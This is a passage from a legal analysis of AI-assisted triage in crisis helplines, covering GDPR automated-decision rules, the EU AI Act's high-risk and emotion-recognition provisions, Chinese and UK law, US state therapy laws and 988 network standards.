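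State law fills part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, has no general exemption for charities. An organisation it covers needs a person's consent to collect or share their health data for anything beyond the service they asked for, and their signed authorisation to sell it. Ranking the queue is arguably part of the service. Licensing conversations to a company in return for shares in that company would probably be a sale, unless the conversations met the Act's definition of de-identified data.

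### Chinese rules and research on Chinese calls

Much of the research on risk assessment uses calls from Hangzhou and Beijing. China's Personal Information Protection Law classes health data as sensitive, along with all personal data about children under 14. An organisation may use sensitive data only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and it must carry out an impact assessment first. To use data about a child under 14, it also needs consent from a parent or guardian.

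Lawyers disagree about whether using sensitive data always requires consent. Article 29 requires separate consent, which a general "I agree" doesn't satisfy. But Article 13 lists uses that need no consent, including protecting someone's life or health in an emergency. On the more common reading, Article 29 applies only when an organisation relies on consent. A helpline could then rank callers under the emergency ground, but would struggle to justify research months later on the same ground.

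Organisations that send data abroad have further duties under Chinese law. An organisation that exports sensitive data about fewer than 10,000 people in a year generally needs a standard contract or a certificate, and above that number it needs a government security assessment. Data is exempt only if it has been anonymised so that nobody can identify the person or reverse the anonymisation. The export rules may apply to tests of closed models like those by Deng and colleagues, depending on where the companies' servers are and whether removing names makes a long account of someone's life anonymous. Running an open model on a server in China avoids exporting the data.

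### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The example system reorders the queue without a person, so its decisions are automated. It is less clear whether a caller's place in the queue counts as a significant effect. A helpline could argue that it doesn't, because every caller eventually gets the same help and most wait only a few minutes. But guidelines from European regulators give access to health services as an example of a significant effect, and 40 minutes is a long time for someone in danger. For any helpline with real queues, the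 argument that the effect is significant is more convincing, because the helpline would have little reason to rank callers if their order made no significant difference.

The restriction is stricter when the caller is a child. According to the GDPR's preamble, such decisions should not concern a child. The regulators don't treat this as an absolute ban and accept that an automated decision may be necessary to protect a child's welfare. A helpline could rely on that to move a child up the queue, but could hardly use it to justify leaving a child at the back.

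A flag may count as an automated decision even if a counsellor sees it and makes the final choice. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score and a bank had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

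How far the SCHUFA ruling applies to helplines is debatable. On a narrow reading, the court was closing a gap between two companies: the bank couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA denied making a decision. A helpline that runs its own model has no such gap, because the caller can hold it responsible for the whole process. On a wide reading, any score that staff nearly always follow is a decision, whoever produces it. The two readings often lead to the same result, because regulators already discount human review that merely approves the software's suggestion. They expect the reviewer to have the authority to change the result and to consider all the relevant data.

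The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

The old restriction largely survives for health data, which limits how much the change helps helplines. Without explicit consent, a solely automated significant decision based on health data must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it must also serve a substantial public interest. Paragraph 17 may satisfy the public interest condition. But it permits the use of data and doesn't mention automated decisions, so a court might not accept that it authorises them. The 2025 Act also created a simpler legal ground for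 safeguarding vulnerable people, but organisations can't rely on it for solely automated significant decisions.

For the example helpline, the safest solution in both the EU and the UK is to give a supervisor a real part in the ranking, seeing the opening messages as well as the scores and confirming who goes next. If this is impossible during a surge, the helpline would need a legal basis for fully automated ranking.

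### Samaritans' caller support plans

Samaritans, a charity that runs helplines in the UK and Ireland, already uses automation that can affect whether a caller gets through. In its privacy statement, the charity says it may restrict someone's access if it is concerned about how they use the service (Samaritans, 2025). Some of these restrictions, called "caller support plans", start automatically when software detects many contacts from the same phone number, email address or device. The charity tries to tell people why it has restricted their access and may ask them to ring its Caller Support Team.

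The Morning Star, a British newspaper, describes a woman who rang Samaritans when she felt unsafe after her mother's death. In a recorded message, Samaritans said it was concerned about how long her number had spent in contact over the past 30 days. The message asked her to contact the support team and began to give office hours.

The charity may have good reasons for such limits, since volunteers who spend hours with a few frequent callers can't answer others. Whether a restriction is an automated decision depends on who makes it. Samaritans writes "if we take the decision to limit your access", which suggests that staff decide after the software has flagged the case. For the decision not to count as automated, they would have to examine the caller's situation and sometimes reject the restriction. If the recording starts as soon as a number passes a threshold, no person is involved in that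 step, and a conversation with the support team the next morning comes too late to change that.

A restriction probably has a significant effect on someone who needs to talk that night. Samaritans could argue that the caller can use other helplines and that a restriction may still allow some contact. That argument would be more persuasive if the recording put callers through to another service.

Whether the software uses health data is also arguable. It counts contacts and doesn't need a record of what anyone said. But frequent calls to Samaritans suggest distress, and under the EU court's 2022 ruling, an indirect indication can be enough. People also call because they are lonely or bereaved, however, and neither is a health condition.

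Whether the count is health data matters more in the UK than in Ireland. If it isn't, UK law now allows an automatic restriction with the required safeguards. In Ireland the original Article 22 still applies, so Samaritans would need a contract, a law or explicit consent whether or not the count is health data. Samaritans Ireland's *Privacy Statement* says that the central charity provides or supports many of its systems. If this system is one of them, the same automatic restriction could be lawful for a caller in Belfast but unlawful for one in Dublin.

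The support team can provide the human intervention that both laws call for, but the privacy statement doesn't mention a right to contest an automated decision. It lists other rights, such as access, correction, erasure and objection. Adding it to the list would be easy and would help callers even if Samaritans is sure that its staff make every decision.

A helpline can count a caller's contacts without AI. A fixed threshold chosen by people would fall outside the AI Act, yet it can shut a caller out more completely than an LLM that moves them down a queue.

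### What a helpline has to explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data in a concise and understandable way, and a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the two sides' interests.

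This standard is hard for an LLM to meet. If the 15-year-old asks why she waited, a rationale written by the model may not reflect how it produced its output. Sending her that rationale as the explanation could breach the duty to describe what the system actually did.

As a more practical approach, the court suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result. The helpline could run her messages again several times with one sentence removed or reworded, and tell her, for example, that the score would have been 70 if she had mentioned a plan. It should be careful about publishing such details, because callers who learned which phrases raise a score might use them to be seen sooner.

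Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI a separate right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a counsellor's decision that relied on an AI flag. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

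Chinese law gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and to refuse decisions made solely by automated systems. HIPAA lets patients see much of their record but doesn't require anyone to explain a model's score.

### Whether triage is high-risk under the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. One entry, quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), covers AI used to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid. It also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

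There is a good argument that helpline triage counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a mental health crisis triage chatbot that assesses how severe and urgent chats with "emergency mental health services" are. Another example is a tool that checks queued emergency calls and alerts a call-taker if one seems life-threatening. It is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

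The argument that helplines' AI systems aren't high-risk starts from the term "emergency calls", which the EU AI Act doesn't define. The Commission suggests looking at EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication goes to a "public safety answering point", such as a 112 centre. A public authority, or a private organisation that the country recognises, is responsible for the answering point. Text messages count as emergency communications, but many charities' helplines don't have this status, and their counsellors aren't police or medics. The list in Annex III is also exhaustive, so a helpline's system isn't high-risk just because its use is similar to a listed one.

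The clause on patient triage leaves it unclear whether a helpline's AI is high-risk. Read literally, the clause covers AI that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense, and the Commission's list repeats this wording. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission treats the triage systems themselves as high-risk, but a helpline could still argue that its callers aren't patients and that listening isn't health care.

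The draft guidelines are not binding. The European Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. The more closely a helpline works with emergency services, the harder it will be to argue that it falls outside the entry. The example helpline should plan on being covered, since the Commission has described a system very similar to its own.

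If the entry applies, adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt the system. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the European Commission excludes scores, rankings and recommendations about individual cases from this exemption. A system that falls under an Annex III entry is always high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to assess someone's health or behaviour. Splitting the system into separate modules doesn't exempt it either, because the Commission would assess them together.

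The table applies the draft to other tools that a helpline might use. It assumes that the emergency entry covers helplines.

| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that screens callers first | High-risk | It assesses urgency |
| Risk flag during a conversation | High-risk | It resembles an assistant that listens for life-threatening emergencies |
| Transcription | Not high-risk | It doesn't evaluate the caller |
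| Draft summary | Probably exempt | A counsellor who was present can check it |
| Simulated callers for training | Not high-risk | No real caller is involved |
| Scoring counsellors' conversations | High-risk for employees, unclear for volunteers | A separate entry covers monitoring people's performance at work |

The entry for summaries is based on a comparison with benefits interviews. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, treats a tool that transcribes and summarises such an interview as exempt if the official was there and can check the text. A tool that added a risk level to the summary would probably lose the exemption.

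The last row may surprise helplines that see quality monitoring as harmless. The entry on employment also covers self-employed people, but the Commission's explanation of it doesn't mention volunteers. A helpline with paid and unpaid counsellors might as well follow the stricter rules for both.

### Reading emotion from a voice

The AI Act has a separate high-risk entry for emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a voice or a face. This entry can apply whether or not a helpline is an emergency service. One of the European Commission's examples is a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass an angry customer to a human agent. A helpline system that moves callers up the queue because they sound desperate is hard to distinguish from this example.

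A model that reads only the words of a text message isn't covered, because the words aren't biometric data. But the Commission treats typing patterns as biometric, so software that inferred panic from keystroke rhythm could be covered.

Adding descriptions of a voice to a transcript, as in the work by Chiba and colleagues, is a borderline case of emotion recognition. Detecting a whisper or a raised voice isn't emotion recognition unless it is used to infer an emotion. A note that says "sobbing" could be acceptable by itself, but if a second model uses it to judge how distressed the caller is, the combined system probably counts as emotion recognition.

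Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned workplace AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Quality-monitoring software that measures a paid counsellor's warmth or impatience from their voice could therefore be illegal, even if it could lawfully be used to analyse callers.

### Oversight duties and their delayed start

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

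Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Helplines that provide a public service may also need to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

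To meet this duty, the example helpline needs a named supervisor on each shift who can reorder the queue or switch off the ranking. A counsellor with four open chats is unlikely to satisfy it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch, so a helpline could formally comply even if its supervisor rarely notices mistakes.

The helpline might also count as the system's "provider", the Act's term for its developer. If it takes a general-purpose LLM and writes instructions for ranking callers, it has given the model a new, high-risk purpose. It then has to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and register it. If the helpline buys a finished product instead, the seller does most of this work, which is an advantage for a small charity.

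These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The later date could apply to risk assessment software that qualifies as a medical device.

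Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so a caller could argue that the right to an explanation already applies. The counterargument is that the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a request.

Systems already in use before the new rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Retraining the example ranking model on another month of calls may not count as a significant change, but replacing its LLM or adding voice analysis probably would. The exemption gives helplines a reason to keep an old model even when a better one is available.

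*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, confirms that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay. A chatbot that speaks to callers first must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious, and a helpline that uses emotion recognition must tell the people it is used on. Helplines must also support AI literacy among staff and others who operate these systems, and it makes sense to include volunteers.

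### American state laws on AI in therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, is one of the strictest state laws. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI only for support tasks, such as scheduling, billing, keeping records, organising referrals and analysing anonymised data, and they must take full responsibility for its use. Clients must agree in writing before a professional uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

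AI may draft a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it. But a professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban has no exception for output that a person reviews. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

It is unclear whether the Act covers volunteer crisis lines. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and a good conversation with a counsellor arguably improves it. The Act exempts peer support, but defines this as help from people with their own experience of mental illness or addiction, which many volunteers don't have.

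The case against applying it is stronger, because if crisis counselling were therapy, unlicensed volunteers couldn't legally answer a helpline in Illinois even without AI. The legislature can hardly have intended that, so a court would more likely treat crisis counselling as a different service. A helpline is still at some risk if licensed clinicians supervise its conversations. A flag for suicidal intent seems to detect a mental state, so a clinician who used it could be accused of breaking the rule even if a volunteer could use it lawfully.

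A 2025 Nevada law limits mental health professionals to administrative uses of AI and requires them to check the results. It also prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing professional mental health care. A helpline chatbot that introduced itself as a counsellor could violate this rule.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits how suppliers can sell or share what users write. The law excludes software that only analyses a person's input to connect them with a human therapist, which is close to what helpline triage does. But a volunteer isn't a licensed therapist, so a helpline chatbot might not qualify. The example ranking system doesn't talk to callers, so it probably isn't a chatbot under this law.

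### Rules for 988 centres

988 centres must also follow the network's own standards as a condition of membership, and these can be stricter than any statute. For example, a flag can't replace the counsellor's own belief that a caller is at imminent risk. Because the network promises callers confidentiality, a centre that sends conversations to an outside LLM would at least need a contract requiring the provider to work only on the centre's behalf, and should tell callers about the arrangement.

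Crisis centres that receive federal funding may have to check their tools for discrimination. Under a 2024 rule, federally funded health programmes had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools used traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, and a centre could argue that an unlicensed counsellor's decisions aren't clinical. It could also argue that its model has no field for age, although an LLM that reads "I'm 15" still has that information.

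The clearest obstacle to the example system is that the network bans using triage by risk to manage a shortage of counsellors. Even if HIPAA and state law allowed it, a centre couldn't use the system on 988 texts during a surge, and on a quiet night there would be few waiting texts to rank.
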